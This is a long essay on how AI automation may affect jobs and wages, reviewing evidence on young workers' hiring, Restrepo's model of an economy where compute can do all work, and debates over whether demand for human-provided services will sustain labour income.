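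Economists call this the creation of new tasks, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known theory of it. When a machine takes over some work, the people who used to do it become easier and cheaper to hire. That gives firms a reason to invent tasks at which people are better value than machines. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* argues that automation can raise wages only if it is accompanied by such tasks or by extra hiring in related industries. It adds that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot press for a share of the gains.

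The theory holds for the operators because a mechanical exchange could only connect calls. The women could also type, take dictation, remember an order and calm an annoyed customer, and an employer who wanted any of these things had to hire a person.

With superhuman machines, this would no longer hold. Doctors would keep thinking of new tasks, probably faster than before, but a machine could do each one from the first day. People could still undercut the machine, but like the horses, they might not earn enough to live on. An optimist could fairly reply that nobody in 1920 foresaw medical stenographers, so our failure to imagine future jobs doesn't prove there won't be any. But that doesn't show people would get those jobs if machines were better at them too.

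There would be exceptions for tasks that customers want a person to do, and superhuman capability might arrive gradually enough for people to change occupations several times before none were left. Today's AI already affects more occupations at once than the dial did. A young woman who could not become an operator in 1930 could become a typist because the dial did not affect typing, whereas a language model can do much of the work in both jobs.

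### Young workers since 2022

The most detailed evidence so far on what AI has done to jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over, and compares what has happened to each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

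They find no general loss of jobs. Employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people in exposed work therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with young people in less exposed work. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap.

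Firms have brought this about by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Base pay has hardly changed. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves, employment is flat or rising, especially among older workers.

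Critics doubt that AI is the cause. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to interest rates, which started to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But jobs more exposed to AI are not generally more sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, has little exposure to AI but is very sensitive to rates. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates began to fall.

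Morgan Frank and colleagues showed that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree there was an earlier decline but attribute it to the end of a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its level before the pandemic. The other 17 have come since late 2022, and the end of a boom doesn't explain them.

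Two objections are harder to answer. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the drop in junior hiring. Their data from online professional profiles and job advertisements support this, but remote work explains little of the drop in the payroll data, and nobody has fully accounted for the difference. Education is the more serious objection. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9, or to 6 in a second sample, where it could be due to chance. Some of the gap may therefore come from a weaker market for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge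 that people learn from books.

The firms in the sample are not typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is over 20 points in both. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for office work of this kind, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

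This time, newcomers are being hit and workers who already have jobs mostly are not, although one study of unemployment claims in California found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI. The dial also closed an entry-level job, but it took over connecting local calls all at once, so many experienced operators lost their jobs too. Telephone companies still needed some of them for long-distance, information and emergency calls. AI has so far taken over only parts of jobs, so a firm can keep its experienced staff, give them the new tools and recruit fewer juniors, much as farmers kept their old horses and did not buy young ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers are safer because they know things nobody has written down, such as how to handle a particular client. Young people who are never hired don't get the chance to learn these things, and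 experienced workers will be less protected if AI learns them too.

It is less clear whether today's young people are finding other work, as the would-be operators did. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds at the sampled firms fell by about 2 per cent, while it rose in every older age group, so growth in less exposed jobs has not quite made up for the losses. But the payroll records cover only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. A 23-year-old whom a bank turned down would not appear in them, whether working at a start-up, studying or unemployed. Feigenbaum and Gross could count everyone in a city, employed or not.

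## Restrepo's model of an economy where computers can do all work

The theory of new tasks, which explains how young women shut out of the telephone exchanges found other jobs, assumes that people will always be better value than machines at something. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) drops that assumption and models an economy where computers can do every kind of work. He finds that people would go on working and earning, but their pay would stop keeping up with the economy, and output would hardly fall if they all stopped working. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

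### The cost of replacing a person

In the model, either people or compute can do a task. A task's replacement cost is the amount of compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. For example, an hour of bookkeeping might take 50 units of compute and an hour of plumbing 4,000, counting the energy to run the robot. If no machine can do a task, its replacement cost is infinite.

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to replace a human at any kind of work eventually becomes finite and then settles at some level above zero, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). This definition requires less than superhuman capability, since a machine that needed a whole data centre to match one plumber would meet it. It includes even therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that total compute, though finite at any moment,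 grows without limit. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, up from 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10¹⁵ in 1980, and cites an estimate that it could one day reach 10⁵⁴.

He then separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Work is a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either more of it or an endless rise in its price. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, science and defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests that this category includes crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges, and possibly academic economics.

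His main result is that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. If only people grew food, for instance, the number of people would limit the supply. As output of everything else grew, food would become more expensive until it was profitable to move some compute into farming.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete. But they show that Restrepo's result holds under a weaker premise, that machines can do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing. Output can keep growing even if sport stays human.

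### Why comparative advantage does not reserve essential work

Comparative advantage need not reserve any essential work for people when machines are plentiful. In the earlier example of one machine and one person, output was highest when the person cooked and left the machine more time for reports. Now suppose there are a thousand machines, and customers want a meal with every report. The person can supply only two meals an hour, so machines have to cook nearly all the meals, even though the person still has the comparative advantage in cooking and still cooks.

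Restrepo points out that trade theory does not guarantee more than this. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Machines would be like the larger country, and they would keep growing.

### From multiplying to adding

The wage result takes only a few lines of algebra. Take one task, and let X be the work done on it. People put in L hours, machines put in Q units of compute, and the replacement cost is a, so

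X = L + Q/a

Multiplying both sides by a gives

aX = aL + Q

The left side is the compute it would take to do the whole task by machine. On the right, an hour of human work counts as a units of compute. If machines do part of every task, managers can move compute to wherever it is most useful, so only the total matters: all the machine compute, plus everyone's hours converted into compute at the rate for their task. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the output. If one unit of compute adds A to output, then

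output = A × (machine compute + human work measured in compute)

Because the formula adds compute and labour, quadrupling compute leaves each worker's contribution unchanged. Economists usually assume instead that labour and machines multiply each other. If output were the square root of compute times labour, quadrupling compute would double what each worker added.

An hour of human work now adds *A* × *a* to output, because it frees *a* units of compute for other work. No employer will pay more than that, since renting *a* units of compute gets the same work done for that price. If a unit of compute is worth one cent, an hour of plumbing pays $40 and an hour of bookkeeping pays 50 cents. Restrepo assumes that people move to whichever task within their skills takes the most compute to replace, so a bookkeeper who can do plumbing would switch to it.

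Work left to people pays less than this limit. It isn't automated because so many people are available to do it, at such low wages, that compute is worth more elsewhere. In Fortune's account of the paper, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) stresses how many jobs would survive because they aren't worth automating. Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility", and pay for these jobs would not rise.

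### The labour share

The same equation gives workers' share of income, which is human work, measured in compute, divided by the total. Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power for a sense of scale. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range he cites, and all 8 billion people work, human work comes to 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second.

| Machine compute (operations a second) | Labour share | Output (people alone = 1) |
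|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | over 99.999% | 1 |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 2 |
| 8 × 10²⁸ | about 1% | 101 |

Pay per person is the same in every row. Between the second row and the third, output grows fiftyfold and workers get none of the increase. If machine compute doubled every year, it would take about 20 years to go from the first row to the second, and less than seven more to reach the third.

The assumption that replacing a worker takes as many operations as a brain performs could be wrong by a huge factor in either direction. Korinek and Suh (2024) note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a simple sum takes a computer one operation but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ operations a second as the combined power of all human brains, but in the paper this is the top estimate for a single brain.

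The first row doesn't describe the present either. The equation holds only once machines do part of all bottleneck work, and it leaves out land, buildings and every machine that isn't a computer. American workers currently get about half. Their share of what businesses outside farming produce was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, reported an initial figure of 52.9 per cent, which was already the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers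 got less than half. The falling share fits the direction of Restrepo's prediction, but many things besides AI can lower it, and it is still far from zero.

### How much the limit is worth

A worker whose wage can't exceed the cost of replacement might still be rich if that cost were high. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that the cost of replacing them could be high because compute is scarce.

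Suppose a certain amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Using the compute for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient. When readers objected that compute would become absurdly cheap, Smith replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so its opportunity cost would rise "without limit".

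He and Restrepo disagree on this point. In Restrepo's model, the total value of compute keeps rising, but the value of one more unit settles at A because owners fill the best uses first. If engineering had so much compute that another batch there was worth only $900, that batch would go into medicine instead and compete with the doctor.

Smith's argument shows that human work would keep some value as long as compute was scarce. A common reply is that this value could still be less than it costs a person to live, just as horses' work came to be worth less than their upkeep. Smith himself says that well-paid work for everyone is possible but not guaranteed.

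### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo argues that wages would not fall that far. If a representative group of workers left for a no-AGI zone and produced everything as people did before AGI, then with constant returns to scale they would earn what such workers earned then. If the AGI economy paid them less, they would be better off in the zone. Competitive markets are supposed to leave no such gains unrealized, so total wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as they were before AGI. Unlike the horse's upkeep, the cost of living in this economy falls along with the price of machine work, because machines make everything workers buy.

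However, the guarantee covers only total wages, so bookkeepers could lose while plumbers gain. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. Today's workers already have many machines to help them, so the guarantee doesn't rule out total wages falling below today's level.

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much compute they need, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which of these happens faster.

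They simulate four cases. In the first, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages nearly keep pace. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse shortly before that point, while output growth reaches 18 per cent a year. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remains, and from about the ninth year there are enough machines for wages to rise again.

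After full automation, the wage in their model is exactly what a worker would produce without machines. With the simulation's starting values, wages fall by nearly two thirds. Restrepo's guarantee technically holds, but workers are much poorer than before. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, saying it isn't clear that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

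Land and energy cause a deeper problem. Suppose each worker in the zone grows food worth $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 in rent for the land, leaving $40,000. No outside employer can then hire them for less than $40,000. If data centres and solar farms bid the rent up to $35,000, each worker in the zone keeps only $15,000, and wages outside can fall to that level too. The landowner receives the extra $25,000 in rent.

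Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in this case, but he expects AGI to increase the supply of energy and usable land. He also points out that wages and rents together still could not fall, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but it doesn't help tenants, who own no land. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources can end wage growth even in the first scenario, their most hopeful, where machines never learn to do everything. If minerals or some other fixed resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages in that scenario peak after about ten years. Smith sees the same danger and wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

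Wages could also do better than in the basic model if compute does scientific research as well, as it does in a second version of Restrepo's model. The level of technology then multiplies everything in the output equation, including the wage. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year, technology might grow by 10 per cent and output by 30. The labour share would still go to zero, but that wouldn't by itself make anyone poor, because wages would grow by 10 per cent a year, doubling roughly every seven years. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automating research raises wages.

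### Whether replacement costs have a floor

Restrepo assumes that replacement costs settle at some level, though AI prices have recently been falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Getting 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

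The fall in cost slows from a factor of 75 a year, when AI first reaches a given level of performance, to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Costs that eventually settle would show this early slowdown, but so would costs that kept falling more slowly for decades, and after two years they are still falling quickly. These figures also track the price of answering test questions, which reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better software, whereas a replacement cost in the model is an amount of computation.

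Whether the compute needed for a task has a floor matters less than one might expect. If the compute needed for every task fell tenfold, each unit would do ten times as much work and be worth ten times as much output. A worker could be replaced by a tenth of the compute, but each unit would be worth ten times as much, so the worker would earn the same as before. The labour share would shrink sooner, and in the second row of the table it would be 9 per cent instead of 50.

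Workers lose when the cost of replacing them falls faster than the cost of other work. Epoch's figures show costs falling by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games. If costs fell at similarly uneven rates across occupations, pay could collapse in some of them while average wages held up.

Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slower than such figures suggest. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year around 2000 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, and they doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. They also cite a study of visual jobs such as inspection, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating those jobs halved every year. A thirteenfold fall in a year is a drop of 92 per cent, far steeper than the study allowed for, though installing cameras in a factory involves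 costs that answering science exam questions does not.

### A gradual or an abrupt change

In Restrepo's model, how people fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, change is gradual. Software that can do bookkeeping may exist for years before anyone has compute to spare for it. When firms start using it, pay for bookkeeping falls slowly, and bookkeepers move to other tasks within their skills. Once they have all moved, their pay rises again until firms automate the next task. Total wages rise throughout.

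If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, change comes in jumps. Until the software works, the people who do an essential task are scarce and can charge a premium. As soon as it works, firms switch to it and the premium disappears. When machines take over the last task that a group of workers can do, the group's pay always drops at once to the cost of replacing them with machines. Total wages may also fall for a time. The telephone cutovers were something like this on a small scale.

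Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the abrupt case, and sees the scarcity premium in the building trades. Workers on data-centre sites earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than workers on other sites, and some electricians make $260,000. By Restrepo's reasoning, these wages are high partly because robots can't yet do the work, and they could fall as quickly as they rose.

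In both versions, pay adjusts until everybody has a job. The model therefore leaves out people like the operators over 25 who stopped working altogether, and it probably understates the harm of an abrupt change.

### What happens outside the laboratory

All this describes a distant end state, and some researchers think the attention to it is misplaced. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, that no milestone an AI company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. After any such advance, businesses still have to fit AI into their existing systems, professionals have to pass on knowledge that nobody has written down, and legislators have to change rules that forbid some uses. He expects this to take decades.

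Reliability is one of his main examples. Over about two years of new models, his team found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but much less useful if it fails at random. He also argues that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what gets delivered. He sees no sign of AI shrinking either of those parts.

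This is a good argument against expecting mass unemployment within a month of an announcement. It is weaker against Restrepo, who sets no dates. Narayanan agrees that AI will transform the economy over a couple of decades, and says his approach holds only until there is a break with past experience, such as AI that improves itself. He also relied on AI being far less creative than people. That assumption looks weaker after that autumn's mathematical proofs, although proofs are easier to check than most creative work.

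Their real disagreement is over whether people using AI will always outperform AI on its own. Narayanan hopes they will, which in Restrepo's terms would mean that some task's replacement cost stays infinite. One candidate is checking AI's work. Christian Catalini, whose work MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes, argues that AI can produce complex work for almost nothing but a person needs as long as ever to check it, so checking and taking responsibility become the valuable part. That would keep people essential for as long as machines could not be trusted to check one another. If they could be, checking would have a finite replacement cost too.

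### Paid but not missed

Restrepo ends his paper with what work means to people. Besides income, jobs have given people evidence that their efforts made society better off, and "the sense that they would be missed". He thinks AGI would cut this connection between work and meaning. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today. In the last row of the table, the same change would reduce output by about half a per cent.

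Restrepo is thinking of overall living standards. National output barely changes today when one nurse retires, though her patients may miss her a great deal, and his model doesn't rule out people being missed in that way. But most people have been able to believe that others needed their kind of work. In Restrepo's economy, a plumber could earn a good living for forty years, perhaps a better one than plumbers earn today, while knowing that the pipes would still get fixed if every plumber quit.

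## Customers who prefer a human provider

For a couple of years Starbucks cut staff in its coffee shops, hoping that equipment would make up for them. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the equipment had not done so and that the company had cut too many people, according to Wealth Professional's *Starbucks pulls back automation plan as sales fall and margins shrink*. Starbucks stopped rolling out its Siren system, a set of machines for preparing drinks and food, and started adding baristas.

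The plumbers in Restrepo's economy earn a living, but nobody would miss them, because customers only want the pipe fixed. But if people go to a café partly for the barista, a better coffee machine doesn't replace her. This is why the economist Alex Imas opens his case for the future of human work, in *What will be scarce?*, with Starbucks. Coffee is easy to mechanise, so a coffee company should be among the first to get rid of its staff, but Starbucks has added staff instead.

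The company's own account is less clear-cut. On the call with investors, reproduced in MarketBeat's *Starbucks Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Niccol praised handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats. But when he explained why staff were a better investment than equipment, he talked mainly about speed and sales. In a pilot in 700 shops, the right staffing had led to faster service and more transactions. Starbucks was also testing software that decides which drink to make next, which cut the average café wait in the test shops by two minutes. Starbucks' *Elevating Every Visit* (2025) presents the new approach as a return to "human connection" and credits the software in the same paragraph. Starbucks also had little automation to undo, since CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas* reports that fewer than a tenth of the company's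 own American shops had Siren.

Sales have since recovered, and WFTV's *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (2026) reports that American same-store sales rose 7.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off*, Grams (2026), the chief operating officer, credits more than $500 million of spending on staff. But Starbucks also cut its menu by 30 per cent, brought out popular new drinks and closed hundreds of shops. Cansler's *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* (2026) says about half its customers use the drive-through, and they see little of the mugs and seats. The recovery is decent evidence that baristas were better value than this equipment. It can't show whether customers would pay extra for a person if a machine served the same coffee just as fast, which is what matters once machines are superhuman.

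Workers whom customers prefer to machines also aren't guaranteed a living. CBS News reports that baristas earn an average of $19 an hour, which is just under $20,000 a year before tax for someone working 20 hours a week. More than 1,000 baristas went on strike in November 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that one of their demands was enough hours to qualify for benefits. Grams says average hours have since risen.

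### Why richer customers might buy more human work

Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects automation to push spending towards what he calls the *relational sector*, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality as well as art and craft.

Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on things machines can make and $20 on human services. If machines cut the price of those things by three quarters, the same goods cost $20 and the household has $60 to spare. If it spends half of that on human services, its spending on them rises to $50 of every $100.

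The argument depends on how the spare $60 is spent. *Income elasticity* measures how strongly spending on something grows as people become richer. Food has a low income elasticity because people can only eat so much. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, though Americans eat more. Imas thinks the relational sector has a high income elasticity.

Imas relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) studied how economies move from farming to manufacturing to services. Using postwar data for 39 countries and household data from the United States and India, they tried to separate the effect of people buying different things as they get richer from the effect of changes in relative prices. Rising incomes explained most of the shift, over 75 per cent according to Imas. He adds that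 in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

So richer people buy more services. But for most of this period only people could provide most services, so the figures don't show whether customers wanted a human provider or just the result. Parents who hire a maths tutor, for example, may value having a person teach their child, or they may just want the child to pass.

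The household in the example also still has its $100. If machines have taken its members' jobs, the money has to come from somewhere else. Patel raised this problem on his podcast with Imas and Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI. People who earn a living by serving one another will spend some of their earnings on machine-made goods. That money returns to human workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human services, or if a government taxes it and hands it out.

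Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy.

### What the experiments measured

Imas thinks demand for human work will keep growing because people want what others can't have, and that wish is hard to satisfy. His evidence comes from experiments in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024), in which people offered more for a product as the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. In auctions, excluding some bidders at random raised the bids of the rest and increased expected revenue more than adding bidders did. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Imas says the amount people would pay roughly doubled, while Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, reports a premium of 50 per cent or more.

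Everyone in these experiments was bidding for the same product, so the experiments did not compare human work with machine work. A company could easily sell a single copy of something a machine had made, so the taste for exclusivity helps human workers only if their products feel more exclusive than a machine's.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested that by having people bid real money for art prints. Bidders learned whether a person or AI had made the print, and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44 per cent and of the AI-made print by 21 per cent. Imas's explanation is that people regard AI work as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make. But he said on Patel's podcast that exclusivity made no difference to the AI print, so the 21 per cent figure needs some caution.

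The two percentages measure how much uniqueness raised the price of each kind of print, not the price gap between human and AI work. For example, if both prints had sold for $50 as one of many, the unique human print would have sold for $72 and the unique AI print for $60.50. Imas found that bidders valued the human print much more highly than the AI print. That result is more relevant to employment, but he gave no figure for it.

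What holds for art prints may not hold for nursing. Exclusivity also requires that some people go without, which suits a painter with one canvas better than a health service that treats everyone. The idea that such desires never run out is still a guess, and Imas called it "my conjecture" in empiricrafting's interview *Alex Imas*.

### Other reasons for wanting a person

People also value things for how they came about. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a human painted it, and an identical ceiling painted by a robot would not have the same appeal. Achievement matters in sport and in chess, which people still watch humans play. The sick and the dying may want empathy from someone who can feel.

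Any of these preferences could weaken. People are often wrong about which parts of a service they care about. Shoppers liked a friendly cashier and taxpayers liked their accountant, but many of them now use self-checkouts and tax software because they mainly wanted to pay for their shopping and file their returns. People can also give up a strong preference for a much better result, and few patients would insist on a human diagnosis that was wrong twice as often. Preferences might reverse if listeners came to value music that no single human life could have inspired. The case for human empathy would weaken if people came to believe that machines had feelings.

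These arguments are hardest to settle for therapy. Restrepo, who thinks enough compute could replace even a therapist, treats the human touch as one good quality among several. A patient might prefer a person, other things being equal, but still choose a machine that remembers every session, answers at three in the morning and gets better results.

Some people already have emotional bonds with chatbots such as Replika, Character.ai and Woebot. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that these chatbots fill a gap for people who had nobody to talk to, whereas a professional chooses to be there and takes responsibility for the advice. Despite this difference, a lonely person who has found comfort in a chatbot may never look for a therapist, so chatbots could take therapists' future clients even if no existing client switches.

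Imas suspects the preference for people will last. He told Patel that evolution may favor it, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Imas said he wasn't making a prediction, and complained mainly that there is too little data. He wants researchers to ask what people would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one task left to a person, such as a doctor explaining the diagnosis.

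The size of that difference strongly affects wages. Suppose patients would pay $10 more to hear a diagnosis from a person, and the conversation takes half an hour. The doctor can then earn up to $20 an hour more than the price of having a machine do it. If patients would pay only $2 more, the extra is $4 an hour. In Restrepo's model, the cost of replacing workers with compute caps their wage, and a taste for human service raises the cap by the extra amount customers will pay for it. A survey in which 90 per cent of patients prefer a human doctor is therefore weak evidence of whether doctors could make a living, because it doesn't measure how much more patients would pay.

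### Work that humans ought to do

Some people believe that humans ought to do certain work, whatever customers would choose. They may think that only a person can be responsible for a prison sentence, or that a defendant deserves to be judged by someone who could have been on trial themselves. Others say that human doctors should make life-or-death decisions.

How long such rules last will depend on the reasons for them. If people want human judges because those judges explain their decisions better, the reason disappears once machines give better explanations. If the reason has nothing to do with results, improvements in machines can't refute it, but it may become painful to stick to. Suppose human judges wrongly convict five defendants in every hundred and machines wrongly convict one. Keeping the human judges would then mean four more wrongful convictions per hundred defendants, and many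 people who thought they didn't care about results would probably realize they do.

The law already protects some jobs. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* argues that rules requiring a licensed professional to take responsibility for AI's work guarantee some demand for that profession. Trammell told Patel that he expects such protections to be temporary, because political systems run by AI will eventually outcompete the others if they are much more efficient. Even permanent rules might not protect many jobs, since one doctor could sign off a thousand machine diagnoses. Jury service does require large numbers of ordinary people, but it doesn't provide them with a living.

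### Trammell's reply

Before rejecting the idea that human work will keep a large share of income, Trammell makes a better case for it than most of its supporters do. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L the amount of human work they buy. Machine-made goods can add as much as 10 units of wellbeing and human work at most 1, so this person has only a mild taste for human work. But K can grow without limit, while the supply of human work per person cannot. Prices depend on how much people value one more unit, and once everyone has plenty of machine-made goods, one more is worth almost nothing. If L stays at 1, the formula gives these results:

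| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Most models of automation miss this possibility because they lump everything people buy into a single kind of output.

Trammell doesn't expect it to happen, mainly because the formula assumes that machines only make more of the same things. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soft-drink sales fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though nobody makes a perfect copy of it, because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Superhuman machines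 could invent new products much faster.

Imas answers that the relational sector is far larger than singing, and that billionaires, who can already buy any machine-made product, still spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personally prepared food. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objects that billionaires can choose only among products that exist now. The spending of a medieval English lord with forty times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends today.

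Trammell's point about time is more worrying for workers. People have only so many hours, and they can't spend an evening with a human performer and also spend it on something else. Most films aren't worth watching even for free, because there are better ones. If machine-made experiences become good enough, people might turn down the human version even when it is free. Trammell gives the example of a free taxi service with slow, bumpy horses, which few people would use more than once.

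Human work would also have to compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and with contests such as wars and lawsuits, where each side buys more because the other does. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector currently makes up 1.1 per cent of the economy, slightly less than mining, and its wages make up less than 0.6 per cent. Some rich people would also rather own the biggest company than employ the most staff. They save more, so over time they will own more of the world's wealth, and little of it will go to human workers.

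These arguments concern labour's share of income, which can shrink while pay rises, as in the second version of Restrepo's model. Singers today are far richer than singers were in medieval Mongolia, though singing is still a negligible part of the economy. The argument about time concerns pay itself, because nobody can make a living from a service that customers wouldn't accept even for free. Trammell himself says that wages might fall to zero for this kind of reason. The argument seems most convincing for entertainment, since customers have many other ways to spend an evening, and less convincing for a bath or a haircut, which takes up the customer's time whoever provides it.

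### A floor of 4.5 per cent

In Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht tries to calculate the least that workers could receive. He supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and that the other 15 per cent of spending goes to things such as elder care, live performance, surgery and skilled trades. If at least 30 per cent of that spending pays for human labour, the labour share is at least

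0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. Albrecht describes this as the lowest possible bound.

But it is a bound only if the 15 per cent and the 30 per cent are right, and he has assumed both. If 5 per cent of spending survived and a tenth of it paid for labour, the share would be 0.5 per cent. Trammell argues that spending on human work may not last, so a calculation that assumes it will can't refute his argument. The list of work that would survive is also generous. Few people care who mends their roof, and most surgical patients would choose the safest surgeon, whether human or machine.

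Albrecht argues separately that for labour demand to reach zero, AI would have to draw spending away from every kind of human-intensive work at once. That is a good reason to doubt that demand will be exactly zero, but not a reason to expect 4.5 per cent.

Workers might still be worse off even if their share of income held at 4.5 per cent. American workers now receive about half of national income, so the economy would have to grow about elevenfold for their total pay to stay the same. Trammell adds that a few star entertainers could receive most of the 4.5 per cent, in which case the share would tell us almost nothing about ordinary people's incomes.

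### How many people, and where

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services, or roughly three in ten of those with jobs. That total includes payroll clerks and dishwashers, whom customers never meet. Imas told Patel that even a doctor spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. Suppose a nurse spends a third of her shift at the bedside and machines take over the rest. A hospital could then provide the same bedside time with a third of its nurses. It would need all of them only if patients wanted three times as much bedside time and someone paid for it.

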